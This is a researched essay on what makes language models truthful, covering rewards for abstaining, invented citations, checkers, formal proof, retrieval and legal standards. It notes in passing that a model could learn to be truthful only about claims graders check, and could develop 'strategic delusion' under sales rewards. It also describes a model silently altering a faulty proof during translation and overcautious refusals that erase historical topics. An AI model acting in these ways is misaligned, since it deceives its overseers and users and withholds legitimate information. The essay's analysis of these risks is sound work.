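He and colleagues found the same pattern in competition mathematics, where wrong answers disappeared much faster than right ones as the target rose. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, the four models abstained more as the stated stakes rose, with one exception. A statistical signal that doesn't amount to knowledge can evidently be useful if it tends to accompany errors. Nguyen and colleagues found such a signal in the scores that models give to possible first tokens.

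Ackermann and Emanuilov have a stronger argument about the limits of the signal. Their account predicts that models will go on inventing details about subjects that rarely appear in the training text. The results on SimpleQA Verified fit this, as do the negative scores of the four leading models when errors were heavily penalized. Their own evidence comes from a system that compared a model's answers with a database and blocked any it couldn't confirm. It let through no false answers about American rivers or philosophers. This supports checking answers against a database, but it doesn't show that better rewards would have failed. They also report that the model continued to give false answers when prompts or further training encouraged it to abstain, so those attempts were insufficient.

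### Do rewards explain invented citations?

Rewards may encourage fake citations, because a grader who likes well-sourced answers but doesn't look up the references can't tell invented ones from real ones. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) registered his predictions before querying any model. He asked 900 questions about American case law, science and medicine. A third called for well-known works, a third for obscure but real ones, and a third for works that don't exist. The main analysis covered three families of open models, each at four stages: as a base model, after training on demonstrations, after preference training, and in its final form.

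Changing the prompt had the clearest effect. An estimated 34% of the post-trained models' replies contained at least one invented citation when the question simply asked for an answer, compared with 74% when it also asked for at least two citations. Longer answers have more room for references, so Naboulsi also tried a prompt that asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. About 45% of those replies contained an invented citation, so length explains only part of the increase. Telling the models that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation cut the share of replies with any citation at all from 68% to 32% across all the models.

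The three base models invented citations less often when asked to cite sources, at an estimated rate of 0.8% instead of 9%. But they often cited nothing despite the request, so the lower rate doesn't make them more reliable. A fourth base model, which Naboulsi added later, did follow the request, and its rate rose from 48% to 72%.

Invented citations also became more common during training. For questions about obscure but real works, the estimated rate rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final ones. But most of the increase came during training on demonstrations, before preference training or reinforcement learning began. Across all the questions, the odds of an invented citation rose to ten times the base models' odds after demonstrations and 17 times after preference training. Reinforcement learning made no further difference.

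This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a reward for looking well sourced causes the problem, since training on demonstrations uses cross-entropy, without any such reward. Demonstrations may instead teach models to do what the user asks. A model that has learned to provide two references on request, but doesn't know two, will tend to make them up. Kalai and colleagues' wider argument could still apply, because developers also use test scores to choose their training data. Naboulsi's study can't show whether that happened.

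His other results leave the question open. The increase was not steepest for obscure but real works, as he had predicted because he thought the incentive to invent was strongest there. He also trained a simple judge using only surface features of the citations. It preferred the final model's answer to the base model's 86% of the time, but only 52% of the time when both answers had the same number of citations. A grader that counted references without checking them would therefore favour models that invent more, but this doesn't show what the reward models in real training pipelines favour. Naboulsi concludes that the reward may be responsible but that proving it would require changing the reward during training.

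The percentages are uncertain because another language model classified the doubtful citations as real or invented. Naboulsi, the only person who checked by hand, found that about a fifth of those it had labelled as invented did exist. Errors of this size probably don't explain the large differences between prompts.

### Rewards reach only what graders can check

Rewarding truth requires a grader that can recognise true answers, which is difficult even for short factual questions. Terven and colleagues used software that marked an answer right only if it matched a listed answer after minor clean-up. They reviewed 62 answers that the software had marked wrong and judged 40 correct. They had picked a mixed sample, so the software's overall error rate may be quite different. Any such mistake during training penalises a model for being right. Graders can also reward false answers. Kalai and colleagues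 note that language models used as graders sometimes accept long but incorrect solutions to mathematical problems. Human raters make mistakes too, and they may also reward flattery.

Longer replies contain claims that nobody checks. Suppose a model writes a short biography with ten claims, and the grader verifies only the dates of birth and death. A biography with two correct dates and eight inventions gets the same reward as one that is entirely true, so the reward enforces truthfulness only for the dates, and any truth in the other claims is incidental. Bowman warned in 2023 that a model that can predict which claims people will check could learn to tell the truth only about those. It would then do well in every test its developers ran, since the tests would check the same kinds of claim.

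Caution learned on one set of questions may also fail on another. Terven and colleagues had better results when they left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate copy to estimate whether each answer was right. On questions from TriviaQA, the kind it had trained on, this selector let the system answer 31% of the questions instead of 20%, and errors among those answers fell from 23% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google, it still beat the untrained filter on average, but its score remained slightly below zero, so refusing every question would have scored better.

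Somebody also has to decide how bad an error is. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a wrong capacity limit for a lift. Users rarely state a penalty for errors, as the researchers acknowledge, so a deployed model would have to infer the stakes from the question or follow a threshold set by its developer. Training on open rubrics teaches a model to follow a stated threshold, but not to work out which threshold a worried parent or a quiz player would want.

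Even a perfect reward for abstaining would not give a model more knowledge. He and colleagues' larger model got 8.3% of the questions on SimpleQA Verified right when it had to answer all of them. If it learned to recognise which of its answers were right and gave only those, it would never state a falsehood on the test, but it would reply "I don't know" to about 92 questions out of 100. To answer more of them correctly, it would need facts from another source.

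## The case for checks outside the model

Facts from another source can also be used to check what a model writes. Many researchers think a guarantee has to come from such a check, because training makes false replies less likely but doesn't rule any out. Lenat and Marcus want language models to work alongside a store of explicit facts and rules, with a program that draws logical conclusions from them. In *Neurosymbolic AI: The 3rd Wave* (2020), Artur d'Avila Garcez and Luís Lamb argued for similar combinations of neural networks, which learn from examples, and symbolic systems, which apply written rules. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and co-authors, makes the most ambitious of these proposals, calling for a mathematical model of the world around an AI system, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets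 the specification, at least within the world model.

The result of a check outside the model doesn't depend on how the answer was produced. Multiplying 17 by 23 confirms the answer 391, whether someone calculated it or guessed it. Asking the same model twice and comparing its answers, as Kalai and colleagues did, is a weaker test because the model may make the same mistake both times.

### How a checker's own errors matter

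Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 of them wrong. A checker passes 95% of the true answers and 10% of the false ones, and the software releases only what passes. Users see 760 true answers and 20 false ones, so 2.6% of the answers they read are false instead of 20%. The software withholds the other 220 answers, including 40 true ones.

In general, if a share f of the model's answers is false, and the checker passes a share a of the true answers and b of the false ones, then

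$$\text{false share of released answers} = \frac{fb}{fb + (1-f)a}$$

The benefit depends heavily on b. A checker that has learned from the same text as the model may accept the same misconceptions, and might pass 60% of the false answers:

| Checker | True answers released | False answers released | Answers withheld | False share of released answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 0 | 20% |
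| Passes 10% of false answers | 760 | 20 | 220 | 2.6% |
| Passes 60% of false answers | 760 | 120 | 120 | 13.6% |

The worse checker withholds fewer answers, so customers who can't spot the false ones may prefer it. A second checker that passes 10% of false answers would cut the 20 remaining errors to two, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first checker's. If both relied on the same faulty encyclopedia, the second might pass all 20.

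When the model improves, a larger share of the answers the checker withholds are true. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were false, the first checker would release one and withhold nine, along with about 50 true answers. More than four in five of the withheld answers would be true, and an operator might be tempted to switch the checker off.

### Retrieval and the demand for evidence

The most familiar way of connecting a model to outside facts is retrieval, which usually works like this:

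1. Software turns the user's question into a search and fetches passages from the web or a private collection.
2. It adds the passages to the prompt and numbers them.
3. The model writes an answer and puts a passage number after each claim.
4. The software turns the numbers into links.

If the software accepts only citation numbers that match passages it fetched, every link leads to a real document. But none of these steps compares the claim with the passage. A ferry company's website might say boats run daily in July and August, and the model might link to that page but write only that they run daily. Retrieval makes a correct answer more likely because the right words are in the prompt, but the model still produces its answer one token at a time, as it would without the passages.

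*Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure* (Bouyamourn, 2023) adds the missing comparison between claims and evidence. A system has evidential closure if it outputs only claims that mean the same as claims it has evidence for. The paper counts two sentences as meaning the same if they are true in exactly the same circumstances, so any paraphrase of a true sentence is also true. In its procedure, Learn-Babble-Prune, a system learns which sentences are paraphrases of each other, lets the language model write freely, and then discards every claim that doesn't restate a piece of evidence. The claim that the ferries run daily would be discarded, because if the boats stopped in winter, it would be false but the company's sentence would still be true.

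Bouyamourn calls a system faithful if its claims agree with its evidence, and factual if the evidence is also correct. Evidential closure guarantees only faithfulness, so a faithful system will repeat the old timetable if the ferry company hasn't updated its website. Checking the training text in advance doesn't remove the need to check the output, because a new sentence can resemble a true one but mean something different.

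The guarantee also assumes that the system recognises paraphrases correctly. If another language model does this job, it will make mistakes, and the arithmetic above applies. An answer can also mislead even if every sentence in it restates a source. A summary of a drug trial might accurately repeat three sentences about the benefits and leave out the one about liver damage.

Allowing only paraphrases would also rule out many useful answers. Lenat and Marcus expect a trustworthy system to conclude that Andorra has borders if it knows that Andorra is a country and that countries have borders. The conclusion doesn't paraphrase either fact. Bouyamourn also describes faithful output more broadly, as whatever the evidence entails, but a system that allows such output needs a way to check entailment.

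### Testing an answer against written rules

A solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. Suppose a company's handbook says that staff may take a sabbatical if they have worked there for at least five years and are not under notice. An employee who has worked there for six years, and is under notice, asks a chatbot whether he may take one, and it says yes. The company could check the answer in four steps:

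1. Before anyone uses the chatbot, an expert translates the handbook into logic. Here, the rule is

$$\text{eligible} \leftrightarrow (\text{years} \ge 5) \land \lnot\,\text{notice}$$

2. A language model translates the conversation. It records that years = 6, that "notice" is true, and that the chatbot's answer claims "eligible" is true.
3. The solver looks for a way to make the rule, the facts and the answer all true.
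4. It then repeats the search with the opposite of the answer.

The second search matters because an answer can be compatible with the rules without following from them. Together, the two searches have four possible results:

| Can the answer be true? | Can its opposite be true? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| no | yes | The answer contradicts the rules |
| yes | no | The answer follows from the rules |
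| yes | yes | The rules and facts don't settle the question |
| no | no | The rules and facts contradict each other |

The sabbatical answer falls in the first row, so the software blocks it. A correctly working solver reaches the right conclusion for the formulas it receives, but it has no access to the conversation behind them. If the translating model overlooks the notice, the answer falls in the third row, and a cautious system will withhold it. If the model instead records that the employee is not under notice, the solver will confirm the wrong answer.

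Ordinary sentences are hard to translate because grammar often hides their logical form. Lenat and Marcus compare "Every Swede has a king" with "Every Swede has a mother". In logic, they become

$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\text{King}(x,y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall y\,\exists x\;\text{Mother}(x,y)$$

where y stands for any Swede. The first formula says that there is one person who is king of everybody, and the second that each Swede has some mother or other. A translator that used the first pattern for both sentences would turn all Swedes into siblings.

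The rules can be wrong too. Lenat and Marcus note that most of what people know is true only by default. Even the rule that everyone has an older biological mother must have had exceptions, or there would have been infinitely many people. They want systems that can revise their conclusions when an exception turns up. A solver that applies the handbook perfectly will also enforce any unlawful rule in it.

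Programs also generally reason more slowly with more expressive logics. According to Lenat and Marcus, a logic that could represent everything people say in English would usually make reasoning far too slow, so most developers settle for a simpler one. They report that Cyc, Lenat's own system, reasons in a much richer logic in real time, but an independent measurement would be more convincing.

### Machine-checked proof

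Mathematics suits outside checks because its claims are stated precisely and its proofs consist of explicit steps. Experts reading a proof can still miss a mistake. Scientific American reported that in First Proof, an experiment that compared AI solutions to mathematical problems against encrypted answers, experts soon questioned several solutions that had at first looked credible.

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs as code. Its checker tests whether each step of a proof follows from the axioms or from earlier results. A complete proof may not add axioms or use the keyword "sorry", which marks a gap. If a complete proof passes, the theorem follows from the axioms, no matter how unreliable the proof's author is. The remaining risk is that the checker has a bug, and running several independently written checkers reduces that risk.

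This guarantee applies to the code and not to an accompanying explanation in English. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example, the theorem that

$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad\text{for } x \ge -1$$

They wrote a faulty proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. The correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1), neither of which is negative in the given range. When they asked GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, to translate the proof into Lean, it silently used the correct factors, and the code passed. The theorem was true and the Lean proof valid, but the English proof was wrong.

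### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results from about 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. In its notes on the collection, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warns that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

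OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). All three were in a group of manuscripts without Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, correcting proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports. OpenAI said an internal audit found the errors, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts with the discovery that led to the withdrawals.

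The withdrawals fit the view that formal proof catches errors, since a sign error that breaks an argument would normally stop its Lean version from passing. But a single mistake caused all three, so they are little evidence of how common errors are in the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told reporters that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs.

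OpenAI used Lean to label its results, not to decide which ones to publish. Publishing only the formalised ones would have held back about 58% of the main results, most of which are sound if Sutherland is right. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, a proof checker passes almost no false theorems but also fails every true theorem that nobody has yet formalised.

A language model is easier to use as a checker, but its verdict is harder to interpret. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, about the release. The model's answer described at least one prominent result as "a serious hallucination". The model may have found a real error or rejected a correct proof, and nobody can tell which without checking the result another way.

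### Does the code state the right theorem?

Even a result with a Lean proof needs one more check, because the theorem in the code may differ from the one that mathematicians care about. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that for every number n there is a prime p greater than n such that p + 2 is also prime. If somebody leaves out "greater than n" when formalising it, p = 3 is enough to prove the resulting statement, and Lean will accept the proof. Such mistakes are common enough that Lean Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures* page, which describes a public collection of problems written in Lean, includes a request for volunteers to fix "misformalisations". According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), four days after OpenAI's release nobody had confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

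Supporters of formal proof can reply that checking a statement takes far less work than checking a proof. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in a 249-page document, each with a formal proof that a computer can re-check, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company blog post. Readers who trust Lean's checker can skip such proofs and compare only the formal statements, and the definitions they use, with the original problems. The Riemann Hypothesis has an especially short statement, which is that all the nontrivial zeros of a certain function have a real part of 1/2. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of it in 17 million lines of Lean, produced with the company's model Claude. Independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof checkers, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just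 solved math’s most famous problem*. Readers can check whether the code states the hypothesis correctly without reading all 17 million lines.

Other statements are harder to judge. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists then confirmed that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem, though they didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes this kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties, and he says OpenAI's proof doesn't establish them. Lean can't settle the dispute, because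 the dispute is about which theorem would count as a solution.

A written proof may also differ from the Lean version published with it. In September, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down after a finite time. Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with its Lean code and found that some intermediate steps didn't match. To control the first m derivatives of one function, the written proof uses m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5 and therefore proves less. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure, using a different argument. The researchers conclude that the Lean code doesn't confirm the written proof, but they don't claim that the proof is wrong.

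Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but mathematicians who reuse a step from the paper would be relying on something that no machine has checked.

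Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem. No method can therefore work for every text, but people can still check a particular translation. They may not be able to follow much of the written argument, though. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. The proof has a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the day after the release that humans had apparently understood almost none of the released proofs so far.

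### Questions without a formal answer

Few of the questions people ask chatbots can be stated as precisely as the Riemann Hypothesis. For questions such as which college to attend or which car to buy, Lenat and Marcus think a system should set out the arguments for and against each option and record the source of every fact, rather than pretend to prove one choice correct. A parent could then reject the argument for a college because it relies on an outdated ranking, even though no solver could determine which college is best.

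Lenat and Marcus reply similarly to the objection that sources can be wrong. A system that records which facts each conclusion depends on can find and withdraw every conclusion that relied on a faulty source. They suggest that in critical uses, it should also notify people who received the old answers. A language model that has absorbed the same error from thousands of documents has no comparable record. But the record doesn't prevent the first wrong answer, and someone still has to discover that the source was wrong.

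Dalrymple and co-authors accept that their guarantees hold only relative to a model of the world, and they describe weaker and stronger versions of each component. A developer could therefore start with a narrow risk instead of a complete theory of safe behaviour. For a hospital's infusion pump, the specification might set a maximum dose, and the world model might describe how the pump responds to commands. A proof would then cover every command the AI could send, as long as the real pump behaved like the model. If a worn valve let through twice the intended amount, the patient could receive more than the maximum dose despite the proof.

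Rules for social behaviour are much harder to write. Lenat and Marcus propose general ethical principles that particular settings inherit and revise, so that a hospital could have different rules from a football stadium. The chatbot in the earlier example answers a question about visiting hours and adds, correctly, that most patients with the wife's diagnosis die within a year. That claim might repeat a medical source word for word and contradict no rule in the hospital's handbook, so both checks would pass it. The hospital could forbid the chatbot to mention survival rates, but then the chatbot would also refuse to answer a husband who asked about them directly. The hospital could allow them only on request, but a frightened man who asks "Will she be all right?" may or may not be asking for a number.

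## The case for enforcing truthfulness by law and public standards

Checks on a model's answers help only if somebody chooses to use them, and a company that withholds doubtful answers may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Some researchers therefore think that developers will enforce truthfulness only if laws or public standards make them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, call language models "incidental truth tellers" and attribute this largely to incentives. In their view, developers build models mainly to be engaging and useful, and add guardrails mainly to reduce their own liability.

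Rules against human lying don't transfer easily to machines. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) points out that penalties for lying often depend on an intention to deceive, which a chatbot may not have. Personal liability may also deter employees from lying, but nobody can punish a chatbot in the same way. Yet a single system could tell millions of people whatever each is most likely to believe, while telling the truth to the experts who would notice a falsehood.

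### Negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues propose a standard against negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. Evaluators would consider what information the system had and what other systems of the time could do, but not why it made the statement, so nobody would have to prove intent. The standard also wouldn't require proof of harm, which is often indirect and which victims may never notice.

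Suppose a chatbot tells a tourist that a museum is open on Mondays when it is closed. The standard would probably treat the mistake differently in different circumstances:

| Circumstances | Negligent? |
|---|---|
| The chatbot had just retrieved the museum's correct opening hours | Yes, because it had the information |
| The museum's own website gave the wrong hours | No, because it had good reason to trust the source |
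| The chatbot had no information but sounded certain | Yes, because it could have declined to answer |
| The chatbot had no information and called its answer a guess | Probably not, because it warned the tourist |

The penalty would fall on the developer or on the company that instructed the chatbot, depending on the cause. Evans and colleagues want the standard to vary by subject and tighten as technology improves. They also want penalties to rise sharply with severity, so that they mainly target claims any well-informed person would recognise as far from the truth.

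Two kinds of institution would apply the standard. Certification bodies would test a system before release for how often it states negligent falsehoods and how bad the worst ones are. After release, adjudication bodies would rule on statements that people report. Governments could set up these bodies, or the industry could regulate itself.

### Why not require honesty instead?

A rule that AI systems may say only what they believe might seem fairer, since no system can avoid every error. Evans and colleagues define three properties, each of which must hold for every statement S:

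$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Truthful:}\quad & \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)\\
\text{Honest:}\quad & \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)\\
\text{Undeluded:}\quad & \text{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)
\end{aligned}$$

A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but a regulator who checked only for honesty would not penalize delusion. Suppose a car dealer's chatbot earns a reward for every sale and a penalty for saying anything it doesn't believe. It would do best if training led it to believe that every car on the lot was in good condition. Evans and colleagues call this strategic delusion and note that a developer could also induce such beliefs on purpose.

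Honesty is also hard to measure. Probes for a model's beliefs may instead detect what people usually assert, and a developer could avoid scrutiny by building a system that is especially hard to interpret. In a network of several AI systems, it may be unclear whose beliefs matter. Evans and colleagues compare this to a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something her colleagues know is false. A truthfulness standard avoids these problems because evaluators need only compare the statement with the facts.

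### Careless speech

Wachter and colleagues worry less about blatant inventions than about subtle errors that only an expert would spot. They call such output careless speech, which they define as an answer to a factual question that appears authoritative but has at least one of seven defects. The answer may contain errors, rely on one-sided sources, omit vital context, give no sign of uncertainty or cite nothing. It may also cite text that does not support it, or summarise its sources inaccurately. The carelessness lies in the providers' design decisions, not in any attitude of the model.

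This definition covers true but careless answers as well as negligent falsehoods. The drug-trial summary that leaves out the liver damage would count because it is incomplete.

The damage from careless speech builds up slowly. Wachter and colleagues give the example of the Scots-language Wikipedia. An American teenager who didn't speak Scots wrote much of it by looking up individual words in a dictionary and keeping the English sentence structure. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to answer in Scots, it wrote as though the language were English with an accent. They expect errors to spread this way from trusted sources to models and back, but no single reader of a bad Scots sentence has a loss that a court could measure.

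Wachter and colleagues searched European law for duties to tell the truth and found only limited ones:

| Who has the duty | What it requires | Why it largely misses chatbot providers |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | Reliable information | Providers would have to count as press |
| Advertisers | Accurate descriptions of goods | It binds whoever publishes the advert, even if a chatbot wrote it |
| Researchers | An honest search for knowledge | It might cover a company's laboratory but not its products |
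| Archives and libraries | Accurate records | National laws would have to be extended to AI companies |

People who use chatbots at work still have the same duties, as lawyers have learned after filing citations that a chatbot invented. Human rights law mostly binds public bodies rather than companies, and the European Court of Human Rights has ruled that people have no right to be protected from false content.

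Wachter and colleagues therefore propose a new duty on providers to minimise careless speech. Providers would have to make their models' answers more factual and draw on a range of sources instead of whatever is most frequent in the training text. They would also have to report publicly on how they do this, and consult local people on contentious topics. The duty is only to minimise careless speech because eliminating it would require an exhaustive, widely accepted body of knowledge to check answers against.

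### What current law covers

The EU's AI Act contains no general duty of truthfulness, according to Wachter and colleagues' 2024 analysis. It requires chatbots to make clear that they are machines, which doesn't help users judge whether an answer is right. Providers of general-purpose models must document them and respect copyright. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations, its provider must also test it, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act's accuracy requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or criminal justice, and general chatbots aren't classed as high-risk by default.

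Data-protection law goes further, but only for personal data, which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep accurate. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025), a comparison of European and American law, describes a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT what it knew about him and received an invented story that he had murdered his children. The campaign group noyb has challenged AI companies over similar inaccurate output. A company can correct a wrong database entry, but a language model may have no entry to correct, because it produces the story from the same parameters it uses for everything else.

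Defamation law protects reputations. In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a complaint by the chairman of a food supplement company after Google's autocomplete linked his name with "fraud" and "Scientology". Although Google's software derived its suggestions from other people's searches, the court held that users expect suggestions to have some real connection with the name, and that Google had infringed the man's rights. However, Google had to act only after someone reported a problem. Wachter and colleagues consider this judgment the most promising basis for a legal duty to tell the truth, but note that most careless speech doesn't damage anyone's reputation.

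A regional court in Munich went further on 28 May 2026 in a case about AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. The summaries had falsely linked two publishing companies to dubious business practices. The claims listed in the judgment, LG München I (2026), include that one of the companies lured customers into subscription traps, demanded money they had already paid and often changed its name. The court held Google directly liable. It treated the summaries as Google's own content, so Google could not rely on the protection the EU's Digital Services Act gives to search engines and to platforms that host other people's material. Wachter and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that platforms might lose this protection if they used language models.

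The court ruled against Google on three grounds, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. The summaries are newly written text, they contained claims found in none of the sources, and victims would have no remedy if the law treated the summaries as search results. Google replied that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly, as reported in ABP Live's *German Court Holds Google Responsible For Fake AI Responses*. The judges answered that the summaries are complete statements and had carried no warning that they might be unreliable. They also thought that summaries would be pointless if users had to check them all, according to Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability*.

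The court ordered Google to stop making the claims or face fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google said in June that it would appeal, so higher courts may disagree. The ruling also covers only claims that harm a company's reputation. If an AI Overview gave the wrong date for the Battle of Hastings, nobody could sue for defamation or complain about inaccurate personal data.

### True but misleading answers

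A standard that penalises only false statements allows a system to mislead people with true ones. Evans and colleagues accept this because they think a vague standard would be hard to apply fairly. Wachter and colleagues propose a broader duty that covers misleading omissions, but they concede that people can reasonably disagree about whether an answer is careless. A regulator would have to choose between a precise rule that misses some deception and a broad one that companies can't easily predict.

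Evans and colleagues suggest that users could expose misleading answers by asking further questions, a method they call truthfulness amplification. A user might ask, "Would I change my mind if I researched this for a day?" An independent firm could also assess conversations and publish its verdicts. Users could then ask the system whether the firm would consider the last three minutes misleading. The system would have to admit the problem, refuse to answer or state a clear falsehood, which the standard does penalise. This should help suspicious users, but those with no reason to doubt an answer won't ask.

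### Can a standard create too much trust?

Li and colleagues raise a different objection, which they call the accuracy paradox. As systems become more accurate, people may trust them too readily and stop checking, so the remaining errors and subtler manipulation do more damage. They think European regulators rely too heavily on accuracy, while American law is more flexible but fragmented and lacks coherent safeguards. Their view of European regulation is compatible with Wachter and colleagues' finding that there is no general duty to tell the truth, because European law can require accuracy for personal data and high-risk systems without requiring it of most other statements.

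Whether the paradox outweighs the benefit depends on how much less people check a certified chatbot's answers. Suppose 10% of an uncertified chatbot's answers are false, and users check 80% of its answers and catch every error in those they check. They then believe false answers to 2% of their questions. A certified chatbot might give only 4% false answers, but if users check 10% of them, they believe false answers to 3.6% of their questions. In this example, certification helps only if users check more than half the certified chatbot's answers.

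In addition to accuracy, Li and colleagues want regulators to look at qualities such as whether a system expresses uncertainty and presents a variety of views. Evans and colleagues' standard already includes some of this, since it penalises unjustified confidence.

### Who decides what is true?

Evaluators would have to apply any truthfulness standard to many questions on which informed people disagree. Evans and colleagues would let them leave such questions open and penalise only overconfidence. A chatbot would break the rule if it flatly stated that a high minimum wage doesn't reduce employment. It could say that the evidence seems to point that way if it added that many people read the evidence differently. It could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, if it made clear that almost every scientist disagrees. Developers might respond by adding caveats to everything, but Evans and colleagues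 expect this to irritate users, who would prefer systems that use caveats sparingly.

Evaluators would still have to decide which questions are settled, and powerful groups may dispute even clear evidence, as with evolution. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture the evaluators and use them for censorship or propaganda. They suggest that evaluators publish detailed reasons, hear evidence from the developer and keep reconsidering their verdicts. Wachter and colleagues also insist that no single body, public or private, should decide alone what is true. They want the rules to govern how models support and present claims, not to impose one official set of facts.

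These safeguards would limit the damage from honest mistakes, but a government that wanted to censor chatbots could leave them out. However, without a public standard, the decision is left to developers, who already choose which answers to encourage in post-training, usually with little public involvement.

### What a penalty can't do

Courts and adjudicators act only after somebody has received a false answer, noticed it and complained. Suppose the fine for a proven falsehood were €250,000, but only one falsehood in a million led to a fine. The expected fine would be 25 cents per falsehood, which might be less than the cost of preventing it. Certification happens before release, but it covers only a sample of possible questions and can't block false answers later. The system may also outperform its evaluators in some subjects, and they must then either penalise claims they can't verify or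 take them on trust.

A legal duty also gives developers a reason to make models truthful, but it doesn't tell them how. Li and colleagues report that Sweden's data-protection authority recommends retrieval, confidence thresholds and human review. These are largely the methods developers already use, and they have the same gaps. The negligence standard allows for this by requiring only what is feasible. But if negligence is judged by comparing current systems, a mistake they all make might not count as negligent.

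Evans and colleagues reply that a system doesn't need to know every answer, because it can decline to respond or say that it is unsure. A strict penalty could therefore reduce falsehoods even without better technology, but it could also make companies too cautious. Wachter and colleagues warn that models which refuse to discuss genocides or violence against minorities can help erase those events from history. A student who relied on a chatbot that refused all such questions would be told no falsehoods about the events but would also learn nothing about them.

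## Do false statements become rare as models improve?

A chatbot that refuses every question makes no false statements, so a falling error count doesn't by itself mean that models can answer more questions correctly. Why errors fall matters to the dispute over what makes models truthful. If models are truthful only incidentally, they should become accurate where the training text repeats a fact or a grader checks it, and stay unreliable elsewhere. If better prediction or better training makes models truthful, errors should fall everywhere, including on obscure facts and in long answers that nobody checks line by line.

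### What a hallucination rate measures

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a widely quoted test of factual errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Models answer from memory, without web search. Another language model marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

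The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

Correct answers don't appear in this formula. A model that got 90 questions right and 10 wrong would have a rate of 100%, while one that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. It is a tiny model that presumably declined almost every question it didn't know the answer to.

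The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model didn't get right, so it is easy to misread. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor*, a blog post from spring 2026, gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. It divides 86 by 57 and concludes that the model produced 1.51 false answers for every correct one. The correct ratio is about 0.65, because the model gave false answers to 86% of the 43 questions in 100 it didn't get right, or about 37, and correct answers to 57.

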